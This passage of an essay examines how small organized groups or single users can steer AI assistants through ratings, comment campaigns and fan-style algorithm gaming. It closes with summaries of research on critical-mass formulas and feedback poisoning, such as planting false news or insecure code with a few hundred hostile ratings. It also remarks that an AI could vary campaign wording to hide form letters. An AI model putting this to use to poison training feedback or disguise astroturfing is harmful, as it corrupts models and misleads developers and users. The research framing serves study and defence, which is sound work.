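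Software engineers at Google behaved similarly, although they were professionals using a tool made by their own employer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 of them for nine weeks. The engineers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which is roughly one rating for every two engineers. About 2% of conversations contained a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to engineers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

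The heart reactions at Meta were rarer still, at about 0.1% of messages. To leave one, the user had to hold a finger on the message and then choose the heart. Han and colleagues noticed that the reactions clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so the rate on other subjects was presumably lower.

The people who rate are also unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that used thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that raters select themselves and that the exchanges they rate may differ systematically from ordinary use. About 76% of the ratings in its sample for October 2024 were positive. In the Google engineers' written messages, by contrast, about 7% of turns were negative in tone and 1% were positive. The products and users differ, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it suggests that a developer can get opposite impressions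 from thumbs ratings and from what people type.

### How silence magnifies a minority

Low participation matters most when one group takes part and everyone else mostly does not. If m of N users belong to an organized group that rates without fail, and a fraction r of the remaining users rate, the group's share of all ratings is

$$\frac{m}{m + r(N-m)}$$

Suppose a system has a million users, 5,000 of whom are organized. If every organized member submits one rating and 1% of the other users do the same, the members supply 5,000 ratings and the others supply 9,950. Half a percent of the users then account for a third of the ratings. If the members all rate the same way, they get a majority unless about three-quarters of the other raters oppose them.

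| Share of other users who rate | Ratings from other users | Organized group's share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 995,000 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 99,500 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 33% |
| 0.6% | 5,970 | 46% |
| 0.16% | 1,592 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 83% |

The last three rates match those measured at Google, in the Chinese assistant and at Meta, but they are shares of messages or sessions, while the formula uses numbers of people. The share of users who rate at least once is higher, because a person who sends a hundred messages has a hundred chances to rate an answer. The formula still applies if N is the number of answers on a subject, m is the number of those answers that organized members receive, and members rate all of theirs while other people rate the usual small fraction.

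Perfect turnout among members is the more doubtful assumption. If only one member in five follows the instructions, the 5,000 supply 1,000 ratings and their share drops from 33% to 9%. When the group is small, its weight depends on the ratio of its participation rate to everyone else's. An organizer who gets 20% of members to rate, when only 1% of other users do, multiplies the members' weight by nearly 20.

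Developers can increase the effect further. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10% because a reward model learns little from data with almost no positive examples. This gave each heart roughly a hundred times its original weight relative to a message without one, so rare clicks don't necessarily have a small effect.

### Feedback that users give without trying

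Free riding would largely disappear if developers learned from what people do anyway. Someone who writes "that's wrong, use the 2024 figures" wants a better answer, but also gives the developer a correction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of those late in a conversation contained feedback of this kind. This is the strongest evidence for Bimber and colleagues' claim as applied to AI, because the users did not have to decide whether to contribute. Learning from ordinary use would also shrink the advantage of an organized group. If nearly everybody's reactions counted, 0.5% of the users would supply about 0.5% of the data.

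Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely with what researchers count as feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found it in only 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4%, and much of it was as vague as the single word "wrong." In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study of training on ordinary conversations, only 1.25% of user messages are positive feedback, because satisfied people often just leave.

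The content of this feedback is a bigger limitation. A correction shows the developer whether an answer served the person who asked, and people rarely correct a default they have not noticed. Some praise is harmful as training data. Liu and colleagues found users complimenting a model for answers it should have refused. When they used the content of complaints to improve a model, the model did better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. A developer can therefore collect reactions from almost everyone and still know little about which defaults users would want.

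### What online petitions show

Petitions offer a longer record of what people do when taking part requires almost no effort. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) points out that a person can sign as soon as an e-mail or a post arrives, without searching for the petition. If effort were the main obstacle, signatures should have spread widely across causes once signing became this easy.

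Yasseri and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing*, checked the British government's petition site every hour from August 2011 to February 2013. Half of the 19,789 petitions received only one signature. The pattern persisted in the parliament of 2015 to 2017. According to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019), the site accepted 10,950 petitions in that period, and 64% of them received fewer than a hundred signatures. Only 486 reached the 10,000 needed for a government response, and the top ten collected 30% of all signatures.

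Signing takes about the same effort for every petition, so effort cannot explain these differences. Some causes are more popular, but timing also matters. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, tracked more than 8,000 petitions on an earlier government site and found that growth came in sudden bursts and that first-day signatures helped explain the final total. On the later site, petitions that reached 100,000 signatures within three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. An organizer with a mailing list can produce such a start, but so can a news story that angers many people on the same morning, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the signature counts alone.

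Petitions on the later site also rarely grew much after passing 100,000 signatures, the number needed for a parliamentary debate. One explanation is that signers do respond to the chance that their signature will make a difference, which disappears once the threshold is passed. Another is that creators stop campaigning once they have what they wanted, which would mean that their effort had been producing the signatures.

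Activity is concentrated among people as well as among petitions. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that the most active 10% of adult American Twitter users wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults, even though posting was free and easy for everyone. In 2006, the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen proposed a rule of thumb that 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% contribute most of the material. There is also a faint sign in the Google data that people who rate once are more likely to rate again. The roughly 200 ratings fell in only about 120 conversations, whereas ratings scattered at random over 6,300 conversations would mostly have landed in different ones.

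Individuals with a high D can therefore matter in the way an organized group does, without organizing. A thousand devoted users who each rate 20 answers supply 20,000 ratings, about twice the 9,950 from the unorganized majority in the example.

### When declining an order pays

Joining a collective action can take almost no effort and still cost participants money. In 2019, two drivers for DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, started a campaign called #DeclineNow, which asked drivers to refuse any order paying less than $7. They believed that after each refusal the app offered the order to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents more. Refusing takes one tap, but the driver who refuses may lose the order to someone else.

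*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign. One order arrives each minute at a base pay of $4, and the app offers it to a randomly chosen idle driver. Members of the collective decline an order until its pay reaches $7, which takes 12 refusals. Other drivers accept any order. Each delivery takes 30 minutes, so 30 drivers are just enough to handle all the orders.

The average driver gains from the campaign whatever its size, because refusals can only raise pay. Who gets the gain depends on the number of drivers. With 30 or fewer, at most one driver is idle when an order arrives, so a member who declines keeps receiving the same order until it pays $7. Members earn $3 more per order, or $6 more per hour at two deliveries an hour. Nonmembers gain nothing from the refusals, so drivers cannot free-ride and it is in each driver's own interest to join.

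With more than 30 drivers, several compete for each order, and the incentives can reverse in favor of free riding. A member gets an order, at $7, only if the app offers it to members 13 times in a row, because members refuse the first 12 offers and accept the 13th. If half of the idle drivers are members, the chance of this is about 1 in 8,000, and even if nine in ten are, it is only about 25%. Usually a nonmember accepts the order first, at a price that members' refusals have raised. Free riders gain most when the collective is large and the surplus of drivers is small. Joining still pays better than free riding if the collective is large enough and the surplus small enough, but members of a small collective in a crowded market lose income to the nonmembers they are helping.

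Crowded markets are normal in gig work. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a large Asian city with 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. They suggest that members work in shifts, which would reduce the surplus of drivers at any one time but also leave fewer members on duty to decline orders. In an encouraging test by drivers in a Facebook group, those who accepted every offer grossed $12.41 an hour, while those who declined low offers grossed $21.15. The comparison was informal and does not show what would happen if many more drivers joined.

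Users of a shared assistant are more like drivers in the crowded market, because a better default also benefits people who never rated anything. They are less tempted to free-ride, since rating takes only ten seconds, while a driver who declines an order may lose the best one of the hour. But they have no equivalent of the case with 30 drivers, where only members collect the gain. A developer could create one by using each person's ratings to adjust that person's own assistant. Rating would then be worth the effort, but people would be rating to suit themselves and might give little thought to the defaults that everyone shares.

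### How much a cheap click tells a developer

Participation that takes little effort also reveals less about how much people care. By the participation condition, someone who spends ten seconds on a rating reveals only that taking part was worth more than 5 cents to them, while someone who spends an hour writing a complaint reveals that it was worth more than $18. A developer who cares how strongly people feel has reason to give the complaint more weight than the rating, and to discount large numbers of quick ratings.

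Governments have made a similar adjustment. The earlier British petition site required 500 signatures for an official response, and its successor required 10,000. Companies may adjust too. Bimber and colleagues describe a 1999 labor dispute at Continental, a German tire maker, in which a union leader dismissed online picketing as a fancy name for annoying people with thousands of e-mails, and management suggested it had no effect. After workers in several countries sent electronic postcards to headquarters, the company agreed to its first general wage increase in more than a decade, though the strike itself may well have been the reason. The messages to the American banking regulators took just as little effort to send, and the regulators withdrew their proposal in March 1999.

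Discounting every rating equally does not weaken a coalition relative to other users. If a developer cuts the weight of thumbs ratings by 90%, the coalition's 5,000 members still supply a third of them, and the unorganized majority's ratings also count for less. Sampling users at random avoids this problem because the results depend less on who chooses to rate.

Requiring more effort, such as a written explanation, could make matters worse. Suppose the requirement reduces participation among ordinary users from 1% to 0.1%, while half of the organized members comply because their association has sent them points to make. The members then write 2,500 explanations and everyone else writes 995, so the group's share rises from 33% to 72%. The developer would learn more from explanations than from clicks, and a careful reader might spot the repeated talking points. But if the members used their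 own words, or had an AI model vary the wording, the explanations would look like the work of 2,500 thoughtful people.

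## How organizers recruit, reward and direct participants

An association that sends its members talking points already has their addresses, someone paid to draft the points, and enough standing that some members open the message. Unorganized people with the same complaint lack all three. Someone must pay for the list and the staff before any member acts, and Olson's reasoning implies that no ordinary member will pay.

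### Members, entrepreneurs and patrons

Olson argued that large groups lobby as a by-product of their other activities. People join for benefits that only members get, which he called selective incentives, and the leaders spend part of the dues on politics. In his account, American doctors joined the American Medical Association largely for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and farmers joined the Farm Bureau for its insurance and cooperatives. A farmer's dues therefore helped fund the campaign against a bill even if he had no opinion on it.

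When people join an organization for its member benefits, outsiders can't infer from its size how many people support its positions. A trade association may tell an AI developer that it speaks for 50,000 members when most of them joined for the insurance and have never thought about how an AI assistant describes their trade.

By-product theory does not explain who builds the organization before it has any benefits to offer. Robert Salisbury (1969), in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups*, compared the organizer to an entrepreneur who invests in a set of benefits and sells them for dues. The benefits may be material (such as cheap insurance), solidary (company and status) or expressive (the satisfaction of taking a public stand). If the dues exceed the costs, the organizer can take the surplus as salary or spend it on lobbying, including for causes that members care little about. Salisbury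 thought expressive benefits were cheap to supply but poor at holding members. People angry at a chatbot this week will sign a petition, but many will have lost interest by the time the developer trains its next model.

Jack Walker surveyed several hundred associations for *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) and found that most of the citizen groups, which people join regardless of occupation, had started with financial help from patrons such as foundations, wealthy individuals, companies and government agencies. A patron who cares enough can pay the whole cost of starting a group, so the organizer doesn't have to win over thousands of members first. Walker surveyed groups that had survived, so we can't tell from his results how many others failed for lack of a patron.

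### What it costs to add AI to the agenda

Established groups have a large advantage because they paid the fixed costs of organizing long ago. Suppose a campaign needs 2,000 people to rate an assistant's answers in a particular way, and 4% of those it contacts will do so. It then needs 50,000 addresses. With invented but plausible prices, the bill looks like this:

| | New group | Established association |
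|---|---|---|
| Legal setup, website and first staff | $40,000 | $0 |
| 50,000 addresses at $2 each | $100,000 | $0 |
| Working out what to rate and writing instructions | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Sending messages and answering questions | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per participant | $75 | $5 |

If a change in the assistant is worth $50,000 to whoever is paying, the association goes ahead and the new group never forms. The cost gap narrows if the new group lasts. Over ten campaigns, its $140,000 in one-time costs adds $14,000 to the $10,000 cost of each, for an average of $24,000. The association also has to maintain its list, because members tire of appeals. If each campaign drives away 1% of its members, replacing those 500 addresses adds $1,000.

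AI developers should therefore expect most organized demands to come from groups that formed for other reasons, such as professional associations, churches, unions and political parties. People whose only common interest is the assistant, like the 100 million users who each lose 20 cents, have no such group to act for them.

In 2026, the White House budget office proposed that political appointees review research grants. The American Physical Society and the American Geophysical Union (AGU), which scientists join mainly for professional reasons, offered tools that made commenting easier, according to the AGU's magazine, Eos. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to sort about 51,000 published comments and found that 94% opposed the proposal. Only one in eight opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, while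 a single form letter supplied nearly nine in ten of the supportive ones. They concluded that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots. But a tool that helps each member write a personal letter leaves no repeated text to count, so the organizers probably contributed more to the opposition than the one-in-eight figure suggests.

### Comments by the million

US agencies generally have to invite public comments on proposed rules, and they publish most of what they receive. Their dockets, the files on each proposal, are therefore a much better record of organized input into an open channel than anything AI developers release. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports an average of 279,000 published comments a year on the government's main comment site from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The totals depend heavily on a small number of dockets with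 very large, mobilized responses.

The largest known case took place on a separate site. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The FCC received about 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that 18 million of them were fake. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 49 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Three of the country's largest broadband companies supplied most of the money. This fits Olson's privileged group, in which a few members gain enough to pay for everyone. According to internal documents described by Fortune (2021), the campaign aimed to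 provide "volume and intellectual cover" for the commission's chairman.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one chain of contractors, in which the coalition hired a political consultancy, the consultancy hired another company, and that company hired a small advertising firm. The firm claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database and most of the rest from a campaign the year before. It had also worked on at least three other advocacy campaigns and invented all or nearly all of the consent records for them. Investigators found that the organizers had ignored warning signs but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Three contractors responsible for 5.4 million comments paid $4.4 million in settlements, or about 81 cents per comment, while the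 companies that funded the campaign paid nothing.

One college student who supported net neutrality filed 7.7 million fake comments, nearly as many as the industry's campaign against it, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). This counts against the claim that coalitions are the main source of manipulation, at least in a channel that doesn't check who is writing. The industry also paid for things the student lacked, including half a million fake letters to Congress. The commission repealed the rules, but its chairman already wanted to, so the comments may have made no difference.

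Until September 2026, it took even less effort to inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the main comment site. Anyone submitting a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised one docket's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on the research-grants rule when the true figure was about 164,000.

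### Renting a list in Southern California

An organizer without members can pay a company for access to its contacts. In 2025, Southern California's air-quality agency proposed fees and sales targets to shift buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, Klink recalls that the company guaranteed results in advance. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its own database and generated over 20,000 messages, a response rate of at most 4%. When the agency amended its proposal halfway through, CiviClick ran the campaign again and generated three times as many emails as the first time.

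The agency normally received only a handful of comments on an item. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Klink believes that CiviClick made the decisive difference, though he said so in an advertisement for the company. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, quotes agency insiders who thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. It also reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue and that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The vote was close enough that any of these pressures could have decided it. Klink did not answer questions about who paid.

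Despite that headline, it is unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. It is also unclear whether the supposed senders consented. Agency staff contacted 172 of them, and five replied, three of whom knew nothing about their letters. Five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were fake, but one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted.

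Organizers can produce large numbers of comments without AI. In July 2026, the US firearms agency was taking comments on a rule that would require transgender gun buyers to state their assigned sex on purchase forms. The share of comments supporting the rule rose from 5% to 54% within three days. Assigned Media's *Trump's proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* found that 2,072 comments, nearly all of those in support, followed one sentence pattern with interchangeable words. Each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times, which suggests that a program was choosing phrases at random. Real people could still have submitted the comments using a generator supplied by a campaign. A language model could have written 2,072 comments without such a pattern for very little money, so its main advantage to an organizer is more varied wording.

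The British government filtered out an even larger campaign in a 2023 consultation on vaping. The health department classed 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) takes this account from newspaper coverage of a University of Edinburgh study.

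### How fan clubs learn and teach an algorithm

A comment campaign sends messages for officials to read, but people who want to change a model through ratings have to influence a system whose workings they can't see. Fans of Chinese and Korean pop stars do something similar every day. They like, repost and replay content so that platforms will recommend it, because they believe advertisers and broadcasters choose stars partly by these engagement numbers.

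For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years with 12 Chinese fan clubs, most with more than 200,000 followers. They interviewed 43 "core fans", who organize the work, and 15 "general fans", who carry it out. Two of the researchers also joined in, spending an hour or two each weekday on likes, reposts and comments.

Core fans begin by collecting other clubs' tutorials, testing them and keeping what seems to work. One heard from a fan who worked at Weibo, a large Chinese social network, that reactions to the top post in a topic did the most to make the topic trend. She wrote a new tutorial, her followers tried it, and the topic trended for about two hours. Another organizer noticed that the video site Bilibili could loop a video on its web version, while its phone app needed a tap every 20 minutes to keep replaying. So she sent her requests in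 the morning, when fans were at their work computers. Most tutorials are pictures with simple steps, because fans participate less as tasks get harder.

Organizers spend much of their effort on persuasion. One general fan asked whether a single user's contribution mattered when others would do the work anyway, which is the free rider's reasoning. Core fans respond with stories of stars who won contracts after good numbers, and then with guilt, telling followers that the star has nobody else. The clubs also use a selective incentive by considering who has done the work when they distribute benefits such as priority access to concert tickets.

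Even so, most followers do not take part. The organizers estimated that about 10% join in simple daily tasks, 3% to 5% in complicated ones, and up to 20% during major events. At those rates, a club with 500,000 followers could expect about 50,000 people for a simple task and 15,000 to 25,000 for a complicated one. These are guesses, and the organizers have a reason to exaggerate, though the range for complicated tasks is close to CiviClick's response rate.

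A large following can also be a handicap. On Weibo, long chains of replies make a comment more visible if the people replying have a paid membership and a recent record of interacting with the account. If they don't, the platform may treat them as bots and bury their comments. Organizers for Chinese celebrities have too many followers to supervise, so they tell everyone to avoid the tactic. The smaller Chinese clubs for Korean stars reserve it for members who meet the conditions. A coalition that wanted to mark down only certain kinds of answers would face the same problem, because careless members could teach the reward model something the coalition didn't intend.

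Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much the fans changed any algorithm, and one of them was a core fan. The best evidence of an effect is that platforms changed their rules. Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list in 2020 after repeated manipulation, and Melon, a South Korean music service, stopped counting muted plays in its rankings in 2023.

A coalition rating an assistant's answers would learn what works much more slowly than fans do. Fans can see within hours whether a topic is trending, but the coalition may wait months for the next model and still not know whether its ratings caused any change. It would also need another way to motivate participants, since it has no star for them to be devoted to. Some users become attached to a particular model, as those in the #Keep4o campaign did, but few people are likely to feel that way about how an assistant recommends kitchen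 appliances.

### Organizations already addressing AI developers

Organizers already use online petitions to recruit people for campaigns against AI companies. On Civic Shout, a petition platform, a group called The Swarm asks people to demand that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous medication instructions and pay for independent safety tests. Signers agree to receive messages from The Swarm. If they opt in to alerts from other groups, the platform also gives those groups the signers' names, email addresses, zip codes and any phone numbers they supplied. One petition can thus build the contact list for the next campaign, and that list was the most expensive item in the new group's budget.

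Watchdog groups recruit supporters with evidence as well as outrage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse and misinformation, tests chatbots and publishes their failures. Its petition page, *AI Platforms Must Stop Harming People*, cites an investigation in which popular chatbots helped users plan school shootings and bombings. The center then asks readers for their names, email addresses and permission to send them news of its work. It tests how models behave, which individual users rarely have reason to do, and developers can try to reproduce its findings whether or not anybody signs the petition. But the center chooses which failures to look for, so its tests reflect its own priorities more than those of users in general.

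Organizers can also direct participants to regulators' requests for public comment. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems' answers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) linked the request to complaints of political bias. Groups that already run comment campaigns can use the same lists and software to respond. Form letters have so far been a minority even of the short comments on AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) set aside 10,452 comments of less than two pages from AI-related dockets, and 2,024 of them, about a fifth, were form comments. Individuals submitted most of the others, though some may have been answering an appeal that let them choose their own wording.

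An organizer who publishes text for chatbots to find may need no participants. Marketing agencies sell companies "generative engine optimization", the writing and placing of web pages so that chatbots will draw on them. Political groups can use the same method. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT was drawing on these fake local news sites in its answers about important US House races, while Google's products did not promote them. The sites' origin is unknown, so they could be the work of a party, a paid agency or one person.

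## How much data a coordinated group needs to change a trained model

An organizer who has persuaded 2,000 people to rate an assistant's answers can't tell from that number alone whether the group is large enough to change the model. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) began the systematic study of this problem. It considers a firm that trains a model on data from a large population, some of whom have agreed on how to alter the data they send. The share of people the group needs depends mainly on how much data everyone else supplies on the same subject.

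### The critical mass model

If a fraction α of the population belongs to the group, the firm trains on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

P* is the distribution of the group's altered data, and P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data. Each data point has features and a label. For a firm that trains a model on ratings, the features could be a prompt and an answer, and the label a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

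The group wants the model to attach a label the group chose to everything that carries a certain signal. In a video, the signal could be an invisible watermark. For the beekeepers who think an assistant is too relaxed about pesticides, the signal could be any mention of a pesticide's benefits, and the label would be a thumbs-down.

Two numbers describe the resistance the group faces. The rarity ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal, so a smaller ξ means a rarer signal. The gap Δ is the share of this signal-carrying data with the most common label minus the share with the group's label, measured at the input where the difference is largest. Δ is 1 if everyone else gives pesticide-friendly answers a thumbs-up, and 0.2 if 60% give a thumbs-up and 40% a thumbs-down.

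An optimal classifier picks, for each input x, the label that most often accompanies x in the training data. The group is therefore sure to win at x if

$$\alpha P^*(x) > (1-\alpha)\,\Delta\,P_0(x)$$

The left side is the weight of the group's data at x, and the right side is the biggest lead that ordinary data could give a competing label. The success rate S(α) is the chance that the model gives the group's label to a random input after somebody adds the signal to it. Hardt and colleagues proved that

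$$S(\alpha) \ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

The critical mass α* is the smallest share of participants with which a group reaches a target success rate S*. Rearranging the inequality puts a ceiling on it:

$$\alpha^* \le \frac{\Delta\,\xi}{1-S^*+\Delta\,\xi}$$

Suppose the group wants to succeed 90% of the time and everyone else disagrees with it, so that Δ is 1. The formula then gives these sizes:

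| Share of ordinary data that carries the signal (ξ) | Share of participants that suffices | Coordinated ratings in a pool of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1% | 9% | 91,000 |
| 5% | 33% | 333,000 |
| 20% | 67% | 667,000 |

A group needs less data to change how a model handles rare subjects than common ones. A thousand ratings could settle how an assistant describes an obscure beekeeping product, while changing its manner in all medical conversations might take hundreds of thousands.

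A group may need fewer people than the table gives. If the signal always takes exactly the same form, all the group's data share one input and only have to outnumber the ordinary data with that input, which takes just under 5% of participants at ξ = 5%. The full 33% is necessary only in the least favorable case, where all the competing ordinary data fall on the same tenth of the group's data. A group also needs fewer people when the public is divided, much as a small bloc of voters can decide an evenly balanced election. With Δ at 0.2 instead of 1, the sufficient share at ξ = 5% drops from 33% to 9%.

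The table assumes an optimal classifier. If the classifier's picture of the data can be off by as much as ε, the quantity

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

replaces Δ in both formulas. With ε at 0.1 and Δ at 1 it equals 1.25, so a group with a rare signal needs about a quarter more people. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in a later revision, which leaves the optimal case as it was.

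Groups sometimes want a model to ignore a feature. Video makers, for example, might not want the length of a video to affect its ranking. Let τ be the average amount by which the feature shifts the probabilities of the labels. Against an optimal classifier, the sufficient share is then

$$\alpha^* \le \frac{2\tau}{1-S^*+2\tau}$$

If length shifts the probabilities by 5 percentage points on average, half of all participants would be enough for 90% success. The group also has to know how labels normally vary with the remaining features. No single user can see this, but members can estimate it by pooling their data, and a larger group gets a better estimate.

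Another result applies when a firm trains a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its average error. Each data point pulls the parameters in some direction. Let a be the strength with which ordinary data pull away from the model the group wants, and b the strength with which the group's data can pull back. In the simplest class of such problems, the group can get the model it wants by supplying a share a/(a+b) of the data. If members can pull nine times as hard as ordinary participants, 10% is enough. This favors people who can submit extreme or unusual data. Someone who can only click thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably can't pull much harder than anyone else.

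### Thirty thousand résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested their predictions on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tag résumés with skills such as web developer or database administrator, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of various sizes. Members of each group put an inconspicuous mark in their résumés. The group succeeded if the model then assigned the group's chosen skill to new résumés that carried the mark.

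When members also changed their own labels to the chosen skill, the group succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the 25,000 training résumés, or fewer than 125. When the labels stayed truthful and only people who already had the skill added the mark, the group needed about a tenth of the people with that skill, or roughly 250 résumés for database administrators and 1,250 for software developers, who made up half the data. Even then, the model usually included the skill among its predictions but did not rank it first.

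False labels are a form of strategic misreporting. In this experiment, members who told the truth needed two to ten times as many résumés as those who used false labels. An association that wants to change a model without asking anyone to lie should expect to need many more participants.

A smaller group could change the firm's model when the model went through the data more times, because a well-trained model picks up even faint patterns. Scrambling some of the other labels also helped the truthful group by weakening the evidence for competing skills. Both results agree with the theory, in which the group competes with the strongest alternative pattern in the data.

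Hardt and colleagues also connected critical mass to Olson's free riders. Suppose joining costs c, a member's benefit equals the group's success rate S(α), and a nonmember gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining then pays if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If joining costs a tenth of what complete success is worth and nonmembers get half the benefit, the group becomes self-sustaining once it reaches a 20% success rate, because everyone then gains by joining. An organizer could pay people to join until that point and then stop. But when a group of users wins a better default for a shared assistant, nonmembers get nearly all the benefit. If they get 95% of it, at the same joining cost, the group would need an impossible 200% success rate to become self-sustaining.

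### Rival groups and careless members

If one association organizes, its opponents may organize too. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to several groups that alter the same training data. Each group still has to overcome the ordinary data, but it also faces a second penalty, which grows with its rivals' size relative to its own and with how often their data carry the group's signal.

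A group that makes up 1% of the population and uses a signal found in 0.01% of ordinary data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 99% when it acts alone. If a rival group of the same size wants a different label, and half of the rival's data contains the first group's signal, the guaranteed rate falls to 49%. A rival twice as large would eliminate the guarantee, though the first group might still succeed.

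The sequel, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), covers the case of equal groups. Four groups of 1% that want the same label for the same signal are as strong as one group of 4%. If they work on unrelated signals, each has only the strength of its own 1%. If they want different labels for the same signal, each loses its guarantee, whatever the groups' size, unless the ordinary data already favor its label. The paper also explains why adding an association is easier than removing one. A group that adds one can choose a signal almost nobody else uses, while a group that wants to remove one has to counteract the data of everyone whose data support it.

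Battiloro and colleagues tested the theory on trained classifiers, using US Census income records and artificial data. In 58 of 60 comparisons for one type of classifier, and in all 60 for another, both groups did at least as well as the theory guaranteed. But the two groups together controlled 30% of the training data, and in more than a quarter of the configurations the theory gave no guarantee. The tests therefore support the formulas but don't show what a coalition of realistic size could do.

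Rivals can severely reduce a group's success in practice. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes groups that could each change a language model's prediction almost 100% of the time when acting alone, but whose success rate fell to nearly 25% when others acted at the same time. Pesticide makers who noticed a beekeepers' campaign in time could therefore weaken it by running their own.

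Members' mistakes can also weaken a group's effect. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood their instructions. Some used the wrong mark, others put the right mark in the wrong place, and in some runs the confused members also submitted a random label. With 0.5% of the population taking part, mistakes in both mark and label could cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%.

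In one comparison, a group supplying 0.25% of the training résumés with a 10% error rate did better than a group supplying 0.5% with a 40% error rate. Out of 20,000 résumés, the small group supplied about 45 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, and the large group about 60 correct and 40 wrong. The large group did worse despite supplying more correct résumés, so its mistakes must have hurt its results. The likely reason is that the model treated similar-looking marks alike and learned the random labels along with the intended one.

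Mistakes in the mark alone mattered much less, and at 0.5% or more they barely affected the group's results. In a rating campaign, the more damaging error would be pressing the wrong thumb. Organizers can reduce these errors with simple instructions, as the fan clubs do with their picture tutorials, but Karan and colleagues point out that they may have to choose between recruiting more people and supervising those they already have.

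### One user with many ratings

Hardt and colleagues assumed that each person contributes one data point and treated any individual in a large population as powerless. But on a platform with a rating button, one person can send hundreds of data points. The fraction α then measures a share of the ratings rather than of the people, and a single determined user can have as much influence as a group.

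Kleine Buening and colleagues had already proved that one strategic rater can do great harm in the worst case. Hillel and colleagues tried planted feedback from an ordinary user on an actual language model with seven billion parameters. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them hostile, the model gave the planted answer at these rates:

| What the user tried to plant | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
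|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. For the false news, 100 hostile ratings had a clear effect, and the model still chose the planted answer 73% of the time when the training data contained 10,000 ordinary ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings didn't counteract the hostile ones because they concerned other subjects. In the critical mass model, this corresponds to a ξ close to zero.

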